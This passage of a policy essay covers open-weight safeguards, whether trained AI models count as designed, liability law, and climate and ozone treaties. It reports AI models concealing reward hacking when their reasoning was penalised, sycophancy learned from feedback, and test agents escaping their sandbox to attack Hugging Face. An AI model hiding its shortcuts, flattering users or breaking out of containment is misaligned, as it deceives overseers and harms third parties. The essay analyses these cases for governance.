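A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 sooner than o3, even though o3 was more capable. Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including capability tests, resident auditors, and a delay before companies use a new model to develop its successor.

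Regulators could also limit what companies use compute for. In November 2026, a report for California's governor recommended that developers disclose how much compute they use to automate AI research and demonstrate that they can shut their models down in an emergency. Wiblin writes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the plan would also let the state cap the compute a company devotes to such research. The recommendations are not binding. Such a cap would not become obsolete in the same way as a threshold for single training runs, but enforcing it would require records of use that chips do not yet reliably provide.

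### What open-weight release gives up

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can monitor how people use it, change its safeguards or withdraw it. It loses this control once it publishes the weights, because users can then run the model on their own machines, train it further and pass on copies that the developer cannot recall. Lessig saw the same problem with open code.

A developer can build in safeguards before release, usually by training the model to refuse dangerous requests, but users can undo this by training it again. Some researchers have tried to make refusals withstand retraining, but Qi, Wei and colleagues showed in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) that two leading methods could fail after small changes to how they were tested.

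Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model seems to work better. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed texts related to biological threats from the training data. Their models resisted later attempts to teach them this material through up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens, and the filtering did not appear to reduce their other abilities. They held up much better than earlier safeguards, though the models were small by current standards. They could also still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, so filtering offers less protection against a user who already has the right documents.

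Developers can also try to defeat their own safeguards before release. OpenAI did this with its gpt-oss models, as described in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). Its researchers trained a model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and found that it still performed worse than o3, which OpenAI had kept closed. This was a reasonable basis for releasing the gpt-oss models, but the comparison doesn't account for tools and training methods that people invent later.

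Open weights let independent researchers examine a model and let users avoid depending on a company that might raise prices or cut them off. Restricting release would concentrate power, much as central control over chips would. The US government briefly had a rule controlling exports of the most advanced models' weights, but the rule exempted openly published models. The Commerce Department never enforced it and dropped it in November 2026, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes.

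Once a model's weights are public, governments have to rely mainly on laws against harmful uses and on whatever control they have over chips. Running thousands of copies of a large model still takes a lot of hardware, but running one copy may not, especially as developers make smaller models more capable.

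## Is a trained AI model a designed thing, and who answers for it?

Developers design the process that produces an AI model, but not most of the model's behaviour. A programmer can usually trace a fault in ordinary software to a line of code, but nobody can do that for a chatbot that flatters its users. People therefore disagree about whether such a system counts as "designed" and who should pay when it causes harm.

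### What developers specify and what training determines

To make a language model, developers choose an architecture, the pattern of mathematical operations that turns text into a prediction of the next token. Its adjustable parameters start with random values. Developers also choose the training text and an objective, a number that training is meant to reduce. The usual objective is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that comes next in the training text.

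A toy model with a single parameter, w, is enough to show how this works. Suppose it only has to predict whether "York" follows "New", and gives this the probability

p = 1/(1 + e^(−w))

If w starts at 0, p is 0.5 and the objective is 0.69. When the next word in the text is "York", the usual training rule raises w in proportion to the error, 1 − p. With a step size of 1, w rises to 0.5, p rises to 0.62 and the objective falls to 0.47. When the next word is something else, the rule lowers w. If "York" follows "New" 90% of the time in the training text, and the steps are small, w will settle near 2.2, where p is 0.9.

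The developer chose the formula, the text and the training rule, and these determined the value 2.2 without anyone typing it in. In a model this small, the developer could have worked it out beforehand on a pocket calculator. Large models have billions or trillions of parameters that affect one another, and the only practical way to learn their final values is to run the training.

At this stage the model can only continue a text. Developers then train it to be useful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and developers adjust the first model until its answers score well. Developers also reward the first model for solving problems whose solutions a computer can check, such as writing code that passes a set of tests. Finally, they write standing instructions for the model and put filters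 and usage limits around it.

People make choices at each of these stages, but most affect behaviour only indirectly. A rater who prefers the friendlier of two answers has not decided how the model should respond to a user with a mistaken theory about medicine. Yet if enough raters like being agreed with, the model may become sycophantic, flattering people and endorsing their mistakes. By contrast, engineers specify filters and usage limits directly and can change them in an afternoon.

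### The case that models are grown

Dean Ball, an American writer on technology policy who now works at OpenAI, wrote in *On AI "Black Boxes"* (Hyperdimensional, 2024) that neural networks belong to Hayek's category of emergent orders. Training searches a vast number of possible settings for ones that work, and nothing in the search favours settings that people can understand. A model also has far too few parameters to store each piece of information separately and has to compress it, so Ball doubted that the model's contents would divide neatly into human concepts.

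Ball added an idea from the physicist Stephen Wolfram, computational irreducibility. For some systems, even someone who knows all the rules can find out what the system will do only by carrying out every step. Researchers can already measure everything inside a neural network exactly, so if Wolfram is right, more measurements will not make it fully explicable. He concluded that regulations demanding perfect explanations would age badly, although he expected engineers to make models fairly predictable, perhaps even very predictable.

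Ball's conclusion is sensible, but it matters less to regulators than it might seem, because irreducibility would prevent them only from forecasting every output, which they rarely need to do. Inspectors can set a safe pressure for a boiler even though nobody can follow each molecule in it. The comparison with markets is also loose. No one owns English or decides what it is for, whereas a company chooses a model's objective, owns the result and can retrain or withdraw it as long as it keeps the weights private. Dog breeding is a closer comparison. Breeders choose which animals to mate and which puppies to keep, but they cannot write a genome, and some have unintentionally produced breeds with bad hips.

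In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that engineers understand the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters but not what goals the resulting model will have. They compare training to evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food, and it produced people who like sweet things and invented sweeteners without calories. A model that behaves well while developers reward it might likewise have acquired drives that make it behave differently in new circumstances. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop anyone from building superhuman AI, because they think nobody knows how to give it the right goals.

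Evolution is an imperfect guide here because developers, unlike evolution, can inspect their products and plan ahead. But the argument requires only that developers miss something important in a system capable enough for one mistake to be fatal.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar admission in April 2025, writing that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work" (quoted in velocityeleven's *Tracing Thought in Language Models*). He called this essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. Ball disagrees in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* (2026), because people built working steam engines long before thermodynamics explained them. Steam engines are a fair precedent for building something without a theory of how it works, but their builders knew what each valve was for because they had put it there.

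Developers know more about a trained model than the phrase "grown, not made" may suggest. Sean Trott, in *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, lists what they know, including the objective, the training procedure, the final value of every parameter and the operations that turn an input into a prediction. But they cannot say in advance which abilities will appear as by-products of learning to predict text, and they often cannot explain how the parameters produce those abilities.

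Trott illustrates this with an imaginary machine of cogs and levers. Its builders adjust it until it emits the right pattern of exhaust fumes for each input, then discover that it can now also drive. They can see every cog but do not know which ones steer. Trott has mixed feelings about the gardening metaphor and would rather say plainly what engineers know and what they don't. Such a plain account is also better for governance, because a regulator can require a developer to disclose its training data whether or not anyone can explain the resulting model.

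### Four definitions of AI

The writer and researcher Eryk Salvaggio thinks that talk of machines that learn and develop lets companies escape blame. Salvaggio's *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (2026) criticises the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), which describes AI systems as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act". Salvaggio compares this description with three earlier definitions, two of them from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries whose wording many governments have borrowed.

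| Definition | What it includes about objectives | Whether it calls AI systems designed |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | Objectives are "human-defined" | Yes, "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" |
| OECD, 2023 | Objectives are "explicit or implicit" | No, systems simply "vary" in autonomy and adaptiveness |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Objectives are "explicit or implicit" | Yes, "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" |
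| UN panel, 2026 | Nothing | No |

Salvaggio sees the designers gradually disappearing from these definitions, but the European Union put "designed" back within a year of the OECD removing it. The OECD also had a defensible reason for dropping "human-defined", because developers do not write out every objective that a trained system pursues. Its 2024 explanatory memorandum still traces the objectives of each system back to a person who started the system's development.

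A definition of AI also matters less in law than Salvaggio implies. The EU AI Act defines an AI system and, separately, a "provider", who develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. Most of the duties fall on providers, and those duties would still apply if the definition of a system mentioned no people. Salvaggio's concern is more convincing for countries with few AI researchers of their own, where officials may rely on the panel's account. The panel can still change its wording, because the United Nations expects the first comprehensive report in 2027.

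Salvaggio's criticism of how the panel explains particular harms is more persuasive. The panel wrote that chatbots had developed sycophancy. Salvaggio answers that human feedback strengthened the tendency, and that executives released the products anyway because their business depended on keeping users engaged. Unlike the panel's version, this gives an official something to act on: the reward, the interface and the decision to release. The panel made the same point elsewhere in the report, writing that the main drivers of harm are "design and deployment decisions", a line Salvaggio quotes with approval.

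But Salvaggio also claims that the panel mistook engineered behaviour for emergent behaviour, and that does not follow. Executives can be responsible for releasing a sycophantic model even if nobody engineered the sycophancy. Salvaggio compares the panel with the UN's climate panel, and praises the latter for repeating that human activity causes global warming. That comparison supports the point about executives, because people are responsible for global warming even though nobody designed it.

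### When a penalty produced concealment

Google has published evidence of how developers can cause a behaviour they never chose. It concerns reward hacking, in which a model finds a shortcut to a high score, for example by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for such shortcuts to the reasoning the model writes before answering.

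During training, the model wrote less about taking shortcuts, without a matching drop in how often it seemed to take them. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the answers that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the 26% increase reflects a real increase in hacks, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4/11.2 ≈ 4.1).

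For comparison, Google did a similar run in which the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, and the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before. The penalty therefore probably caused the silence. The run was small and not part of any model Google sells, so the percentages may not carry over to other models.

Both sides of the dispute can use this result. Nobody at Google specified concealment or asked for it in a prompt, which counts against Salvaggio's suggestion that developers elicit deceptive behaviour through the language of their prompts. But a human decision about what to penalise caused the concealment, and Google could identify that decision and avoid repeating it. The company now cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what models write in their reasoning. The developers had a specification to edit, but it described the training rather than the model,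 and they learned what their edit did only by measuring the result.

### Can researchers read what nobody wrote?

If researchers could interpret the inner workings of a trained model, its makers might gain much of the knowledge that a car maker gets from design drawings. The obvious place to start is the neuron, a unit that produces a strong signal for some inputs and a weak one for others. Early results were discouraging. In an image model called InceptionV1, a single neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers attributed this to superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neuron.

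Researchers then tried training a second model to untangle the first. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, this raised high hopes in 2023 but disappointed people within about two years. Different teams produced different maps of the same model, and a feature that supposedly meant "God" could respond to text with no religious content.

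In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had helped to popularise superposition, announced that the idea was mostly a mistake. His *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* reinterprets the cat-and-car neuron as a detector of V shapes. He thinks many other neurons look jumbled because they branch out during training. One first responded to "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, if strong positive and strong negative signals are counted separately. About 7% have two related functions, and he cannot yet explain 2–4%.

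Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as a single job. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports an improvement for an older model, GPT-2 XL, from 1.7% of neurons in 2023 to about 70% of a sample of 500 now. Zvi, in *I Can See Everything*, cautions against treating the jump from 1.7% to 90% as a like-for-like comparison. Cammarata's employer, Goodfire, sells interpretability work, so it has an interest in the optimistic answer.

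Other measurements support a more modest version of his view. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper from Goodfire, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron signals in one part of a newer Qwen model. The model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%, so its predictions seem to depend mostly on the strong signals, which are the easiest to describe. Given a short description of a neuron, a second model was 95% accurate at distinguishing passages that would activate it from random text. However, some neurons had mixed roles.

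Shone and Dunlap (2026), working at Anthropic, a rival company, reached a similar result by a different method in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron has an odd but easy to understand role, adding the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel.

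Understanding a model takes much more than understanding its individual neurons. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, says Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that the findings do not change the overall picture much. Nanda also points out that neurons that look harmless individually could cause harm in combination.

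A better test is whether anyone can use the neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that adjusting neurons steered a model about as well as methods that require extra training. Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours deliberately hidden in a model. Using neurons, Shone and Dunlap also found that most of the methods tested for making a model forget hazardous knowledge seemed to hide it instead of removing it.

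These findings weaken Ball's 2024 argument but not his description of how models come about. He still thinks models are grown, but the findings have led him to suspect that researchers may be able to read them by studying how they grew. Reading a model does not make it designed, just as sequencing the wolf genome did not make anyone the designer of wolves, but it gives developers some of the advantages of having designed it, including the chance to find a fault before somebody gets hurt. A developer who ignores that chance will find it harder to plead ignorance in court.

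### When is a design defective?

Lawyers have long had to decide when a manufacturer should have designed a product differently. The most influential American statement on this question is the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a summary of the law by the American Law Institute. It treats a design as defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks of harm and omitting it made the product not reasonably safe. This test is close to the weak form of the design claim, applied to safety.

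The comparison is essentially one of costs and benefits. The judge Learned Hand gave a famous formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose. Applied to an alternative design, it becomes

B < (N₀ − N₁) × L

where B is the yearly cost of the alternative, N₀ and N₁ are the expected numbers of injuries without and with it, and L is the average loss from an injury. If the inequality holds, the company should have adopted the alternative.

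Suppose a chatbot's bad advice about medicines seriously poisons 40 people a year, at an average loss of $2 million each. The company could have checked the chatbot's answers about doses against a medical database, which would have prevented 30 of the poisonings and $60 million in losses. The check would have cost $10 million to run, and the delays would have cost users another $15 million in convenience. The design is defective because the check's total cost of $25 million is less than the $60 million in losses it would have prevented.

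If the database would have prevented only 10 poisonings, the benefit would be $20 million, and the company would win. It would also win if the check prevented 30 poisonings but made the chatbot so cautious that 20 other people failed to get urgent advice and suffered equally serious harm. Google's misapplied penalty shows how this kind of side effect can be missed, because anyone who counted only the hacks that the model mentioned would have thought the change had worked. Juries seldom have such exact figures, but lawyers on each side will argue about the same quantities.

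This arithmetic depends on whether the alternative works, which people can find out by testing two versions, without knowing which parameters produced the bad advice. But testing a different way of training a large model takes money and access that usually only the developer has. Injured users can more easily challenge the parts that engineers specified directly, such as age checks, time limits and warnings.

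An opaque model therefore helps its developer when the injured person has the burden of proof, and hurts it when the developer does. The Restatement puts the burden on the injured person, who must show that a reasonable alternative design existed. In California, the state supreme court held in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978) that once the injured person shows that the design caused the harm, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

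### Chatbots and social media in court

Courts first had to decide whether a chatbot is a product. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son became attached to one and killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her design-defect claims go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its lack of effective age checks, but not for claims about the ideas in the conversations. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether a reasonable alternative design existed.

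Judges have made a similar distinction in social media cases. In 2023 the federal judge handling hundreds of lawsuits over harm to young people assessed the platforms feature by feature. She allowed claims about weak parental controls and age checks but blocked several others, including some about recommendation algorithms, because American law protects platforms that publish other people's material. In parallel cases, a California state judge rejected the product-liability theory but allowed claims of negligence, or failure to take reasonable care. In March 2026, in the first of those cases to reach a verdict, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent.

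At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm from ChatGPT by November 2026, according to the Associated Press article *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The states allege that the chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and preys on vulnerable people by pretending to care about them. OpenAI says it has built in protections for children and will keep improving them.

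California's own suit, filed on 16 November 2026, concerns an experiment, not a product on sale. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a supposedly isolated environment and spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. About 700 agents took part, and the state alleges that OpenAI found out only when Hugging Face told it. The state also says that OpenAI has reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

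The state accuses OpenAI of unfair competition, partly for misleading the public about its safety, and of creating a public nuisance. It did not plead a design defect. Design-defect law mainly covers products that a company has supplied to others, and these agents were still in the laboratory. For the nuisance claim, however, the state argues that the danger of testing in this way outweighs its social value, so a court would have to weigh risks against benefits much as it would in a design-defect case.

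In a statement reported in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. That may be a good argument against punishing only one company, but it does little to show that the harm was unavoidable, since a whole industry can be careless. No court has ruled on the case yet.

### Does the maker have to foresee the behaviour?

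The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI's models "do not behave predictably" and that the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable". Both claims can be true. Nobody could have predicted which company the agents would attack or how, but according to the state, OpenAI knew that its models had advanced hacking skills and often broke rules to finish a task, and it tested them without their usual safeguards in a flawed enclosure.

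Negligence law has generally required a company to foresee the kind of harm, but not the exact sequence of events. A builder who leaves an open pit beside a school can be liable without having predicted which child would fall in. If a model is well known to be unpredictable, that is a reason to take more care with it. The growth metaphor therefore gives developers less protection than Salvaggio fears, and it may count against them.

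Since January 2026, a California law has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they took reasonable care or that something else caused the injury.

Some laws impose responsibility without requiring foresight. In *Barker*, the court allowed juries to judge a design with hindsight. At common law, the owner of a tiger must pay if it mauls somebody, however strong the cage was. The owner is responsible because they chose to keep a dangerous animal, even though they did not design it.

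The European Union has taken an intermediate position. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Courts must consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. The injured person does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, but the manufacturer can usually escape liability by showing that nobody, inside or outside the company, could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. If tools for reading a model's neurons become reliable, developers will find this defence harder to use.

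Developers cannot take precautions against harm that nobody could foresee, which is a drawback of holding them liable for it. The economist Steven Shavell gave the main reply in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). A company that pays only when it is careless has no reason to limit an activity that remains dangerous even when done carefully. Making it pay for all the harm leads it to do less of the activity, or wait until it is safer. For AI, that means releasing fewer models or testing them for longer. But people also have to wait for useful models, and small developers may be unable to afford insurance.

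All of these rules require a defendant, who can be hard to identify when somebody downloads an open-weight model, removes its safeguards and builds a product on it. There may be several developers, each of whom made only part of what caused the harm. The European directive exempts free and open-source software that people supply outside a business, but a company that sells a product containing such software can be liable for the software's defects, even if the company trained none of the model.

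## Does climate policy govern nature or machines?

Climate policy mostly governs machines, farms and land. No government can change how the atmosphere responds to carbon dioxide, but governments can close coal plants, tighten the rules for car engines or pay landowners to leave forests standing. People designed most of the equipment that these policies try to change. Supporters of the design claim often cite the climate as an example of an undesigned system, so they have to explain why governments find that equipment so hard to govern.

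### Power stations, cars and cattle

Fossil fuels account for more than two-thirds of greenhouse gas emissions, according to Down To Earth's *Emissions Gap Report 2026* (2026). Engineers designed the boilers, engines and furnaces that burn them. Much of the rest comes from farming and clearing land, where people have designed less of what produces the emissions. For example, farmers bred cattle for milk and beef, but nobody designed the microbes in a cow's stomach that produce methane.

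Proposed targets also mostly concern equipment. Scripps News' *UN report calls out US emissions* (2026) describes a scenario from the UN Environment Programme in which the world triples its renewable electricity capacity by 2035 and cuts coal-fired generation by at least 75%. Governments also act on equipment when they weaken climate policy. The Trump administration has ordered coal plants to stay open past their planned closing dates and rolled back fuel-efficiency standards.

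Critics can therefore cite the difficulty of climate policy as evidence against the design claim. Supporters can fall back on its weak form, since engineers can build electric cars and wind turbines. But chemistry limits what engineers can do with existing machines. Burning 12 tonnes of carbon always produces 44 tonnes of CO2, and the same reaction releases the useful heat. An engineer can make a boiler burn less coal, or capture the gas afterwards, but cannot make coal that burns without producing CO2. Because the dangerous property comes with the useful one, as with the atom bomb, governments mostly have to replace the technology.

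### What the atmosphere adds

A better reply is that the atmosphere adds difficulties of its own, which no legislator can remove. One is how long CO2 lasts. Joos, Roth and colleagues (2013), in *Carbon dioxide and climate impulse response functions for the computation of greenhouse gas metrics*, combined the results of many models to estimate how much of a release is still in the air after t years:

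share remaining = 0.217 + 0.224e^(−t/394) + 0.282e^(−t/36.5) + 0.276e^(−t/4.30)

The last three terms shrink at different speeds because plants and surface water absorb CO2 quickly, while the deep ocean takes centuries. The first term stays constant over the thousand years the formula covers. Reactions with rocks and sediments remove the CO2 it represents over many thousands of years.

The table compares CO2 with two chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the synthetic gases that damaged the ozone layer. CFCs decay at a roughly steady rate, with average lifetimes of about 52 years for CFC-11 and 102 years for CFC-12.

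| Years after release | CO2 remaining | CFC-11 remaining | CFC-12 remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60% | 68% | 82% |
| 100 | 41% | 15% | 38% |
| 500 | 28% | Under 0.01% | 0.7% |

Warming also lags behind emissions because the oceans heat up slowly. Ricke and Caldeira estimated in *Maximum warming occurs about one decade after a carbon dioxide emission* (2014) that the delay is typically about ten years. If the world stopped emitting CO2, warming would roughly stop, but the warming that had already occurred would persist for centuries.

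Warming therefore depends on the total amount of CO2 that people have ever emitted. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) reports that five more years of emissions at the current rate would add about 200 billion tonnes and raise peak warming by around 0.1°C. To bring warming back down to 1.5°C by 2100, people would have to remove about 320 billion tonnes from the air, equal to eight years of emissions, and UNEP is not sure they can.

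Some changes would continue even if temperatures fell. As the top of an ice sheet melts, its surface sinks into lower, warmer air, which melts it faster. Beyond some threshold, this can go on until most of the ice has gone. *Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points* (Armstrong McKay et al., 2022) estimates that Greenland's threshold is about 1.5°C but could be anywhere from 0.8°C to 3°C. Legislators cannot change such a threshold, and they do not know exactly where it is.

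Machines usually respond much faster than the climate does. Operators can halt the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor within seconds by inserting control rods. Radioactive decay still keeps heating the fuel, at about 6% of full power just after shutdown and under 1% a day later. At Three Mile Island, this heat melted fuel after the chain reaction had stopped. Designed systems can have dangerous delays too, but few last as long as the climate's.

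These facts make mistakes about the climate unusually hard to correct, but they don't explain why governments have failed to cut emissions. CFC-12 lasts about as long as CO2 during the first century after its release, yet governments have almost entirely stopped its production.

### Two treaties about the same air

The ozone layer, high in the atmosphere, absorbs ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift up there and break apart, releasing chlorine. Each chlorine atom (Cl) turns ozone (O3) into ordinary oxygen (O2) in two steps:

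Cl + O3 → ClO + O2

ClO + O → Cl + O2

The chlorine atom is free again at the end, so a single one can destroy thousands of ozone molecules.

In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve CFC use in rich countries by 1998, and soon strengthened this to a complete phase-out. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required rich countries to bring their greenhouse gas emissions about 5% below 1990 levels on average between 2008 and 2012. The legal scholar Jesse Reynolds points out in Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* that Montreal was a model for Kyoto. Both treaties tried to protect the atmosphere by setting targets and deadlines for cutting pollution from human activity.

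The American law professor Cass Sunstein, in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), explains their different fates mainly by what the United States expected to gain. These are the estimates that he thinks best reflect what American officials believed, in billions of dollars:

| Effect on the United States | Montreal (1985 dollars) | Kyoto (1990 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits if all parties complied | 3,575 | 12 |
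| Costs | 21 | 325 |
| Benefits if it acted alone | 1,373 | About 0 |

Each dollar spent on the Montreal Protocol would have brought Americans about $170 in benefits, compared with 4 cents for the Kyoto Protocol. The United States would have gained from cutting CFCs even if it had acted alone. It ratified Montreal unanimously. The Senate voted 95–0 against accepting a treaty like Kyoto, which the United States later signed but never ratified.

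The figures are open to dispute. The large benefits estimated for Montreal depend on a forecast that, without controls, more than five million Americans would die of skin cancer by 2165, and on giving considerable weight to deaths that far in the future. The Kyoto figures come from the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer, who estimated that the treaty would reduce warming by only 0.03°C by 2100. Sunstein accepts that more attention to catastrophic warming would raise the estimated benefits. His explanation requires only that officials found the estimates believable at the time, but it is less useful for deciding whether they were right to reject Kyoto.

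Kyoto's effect on temperature was tiny partly because past emissions stay in the atmosphere for a long time. It was also tiny because the treaty set no limits for China, India or other developing countries, and required only modest cuts from developed countries.

The countries that caused climate change also had less to lose from it. Sunstein uses an estimate that 2.5°C of warming would cost India 4.9% of its national income and Africa 3.9%, but the United States only 0.45% and China 0.22%. With ozone depletion, the main polluters were also the likely victims. Reynolds notes that they were mostly rich countries at high latitudes, close to the growing holes in the ozone layer.

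Governments also had far fewer companies to deal with under the Montreal Protocol. Pieter Winsemius, a former Dutch environment minister, said in 1988 that only 38 companies made CFCs and "you can put them all in one room". He added that nobody could do the same with the producers of CO2, because they include all the world's utilities and industries. A reader quotes him in a comment on *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*, an essay by the American political scientist Roger Pielke Jr.

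The negotiators of the Montreal Protocol discouraged countries from staying out by restricting trade in CFCs with those that did not join. A company therefore could not escape the treaty by moving its factory to one of those countries and exporting from there. Developing countries could increase their use of CFCs for ten years before cutting it, and received money from a fund that started at $240 million. Every country eventually joined.

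Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016), in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the First Commitment Period*, found that all 36 countries that took full part in the treaty met their targets, although nine did so by buying credits for reductions elsewhere. Global emissions still rose because the treaty covered too few countries and required too little.

### Which came first, substitutes or regulation?

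Governments that want to repeat the success of the Montreal Protocol should regulate first if regulation produced the substitutes for CFCs. If the substitutes were already available, Montreal was an easy case, and governments should wait for inventors to develop substitutes before regulating.

Pielke stresses the role of technology. DuPont, which had about 25% of the world market for CFCs, identified a leading alternative, HFC-134a, in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980. Congress began with uses that people could easily do without, such as propelling hairspray. Pielke also doubts that public alarm was decisive, because Americans ranked ozone 14th among 28 environmental problems in a poll taken a few months after governments agreed on the treaty.

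But regulation also came early. Congress authorised controls in 1977, and the government banned CFCs in most spray cans the next year. DuPont cut back its research on substitutes in the early 1980s, when new rules seemed unlikely, and took it up again in 1986 as negotiations became serious. Sunstein thinks earlier American rules gave companies a reason to innovate and left them with less to lose from a treaty. American shoppers had cut their demand for spray cans by more than half before the 1978 ban.

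Pielke agrees that the influence ran in both directions. He quotes the political scientist Karen Litfin, who described a chicken-and-egg problem in which there could be no substitutes without regulation, and many people would not accept regulation without the promise of substitutes. This account is the most convincing, because DuPont had a promising molecule for a decade but did not develop it seriously until it expected a market.

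This history gives some support to the design claim. Chemists developed CFCs in the late 1920s as refrigerants that would neither burn nor poison anyone, and they could later make a chlorine-free molecule that cooled food just as well. Nobody can substitute another molecule for CO2, because it is a by-product of burning carbon and not an ingredient that someone chose.

The new molecules, hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) such as HFC-134a, do not deplete ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In the Kigali Amendment of 2016, governments agreed to reduce HFCs too under the Montreal treaty, which should avoid 0.3–0.5°C of warming by 2100, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026). That is at least ten times the effect that Nordhaus and Boyer expected from Kyoto, although the two estimates use different assumptions. Governments can therefore limit global warming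 fairly well when it comes from a product with few makers and good substitutes.

### Ozone and climate in 2026

The ozone layer is recovering slowly. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that the 2022 scientific assessment projected a return to 1980 levels by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The full 2026 assessment is due at the end of the year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

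The ozone layer may take longer to recover than the 2022 assessment suggested. The Montreal Protocol exempts chemicals that factories use up in making other products, because its negotiators assumed that only 0.5% would escape. In *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) argue that these leaks are slowing the recovery. Leaks and space debris together could delay it by up to a decade, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026).

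In September 2026 the Antarctic ozone hole was the largest in ten years, mainly because of unusual winds. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) puts the hole's area at 10.5 million square miles. It quotes the atmospheric scientist Paul Newman, who calculates that the hole would have been 1–2 million square miles larger if levels of ozone-damaging chemicals were still as high as in 2000. Weather can hide the effect of a successful policy for a year or more.

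The climate figures are much worse. Countries emitted greenhouse gases equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of CO2 in 2025, about the same as in 2024, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). UNEP now considers it impossible to avoid passing 1.5°C of warming by a significant margin. The table compares the cuts in countries' current pledges with the cuts that would limit peak warming to 1.7–1.8°C and give an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100.

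| Year | Cut needed from 2025 level | Cut if countries keep their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 18% | 5–8% |
| 2035 | 45% | 11–15% |

Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), which reprints UNEP's summary, puts the 2035 emissions gap at 16 billion tonnes even if countries meet their more ambitious pledges, which depend on conditions such as foreign aid. Current policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming by the end of the century.

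Policy has still had some effect. Emissions grew by 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 but by 0.8% a year after that. Over the past decade, 63 countries have reduced their emissions, while 124 have increased them.

### How the air exposed illegal production

*An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) reported that the decline in the gas's concentration slowed sharply after 2012. Countries had reported almost no production of CFC-11 since 2006, so the decline should have gradually sped up.

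Scientists can calculate emissions from measurements of the air because they know roughly how fast CFC-11 breaks down:

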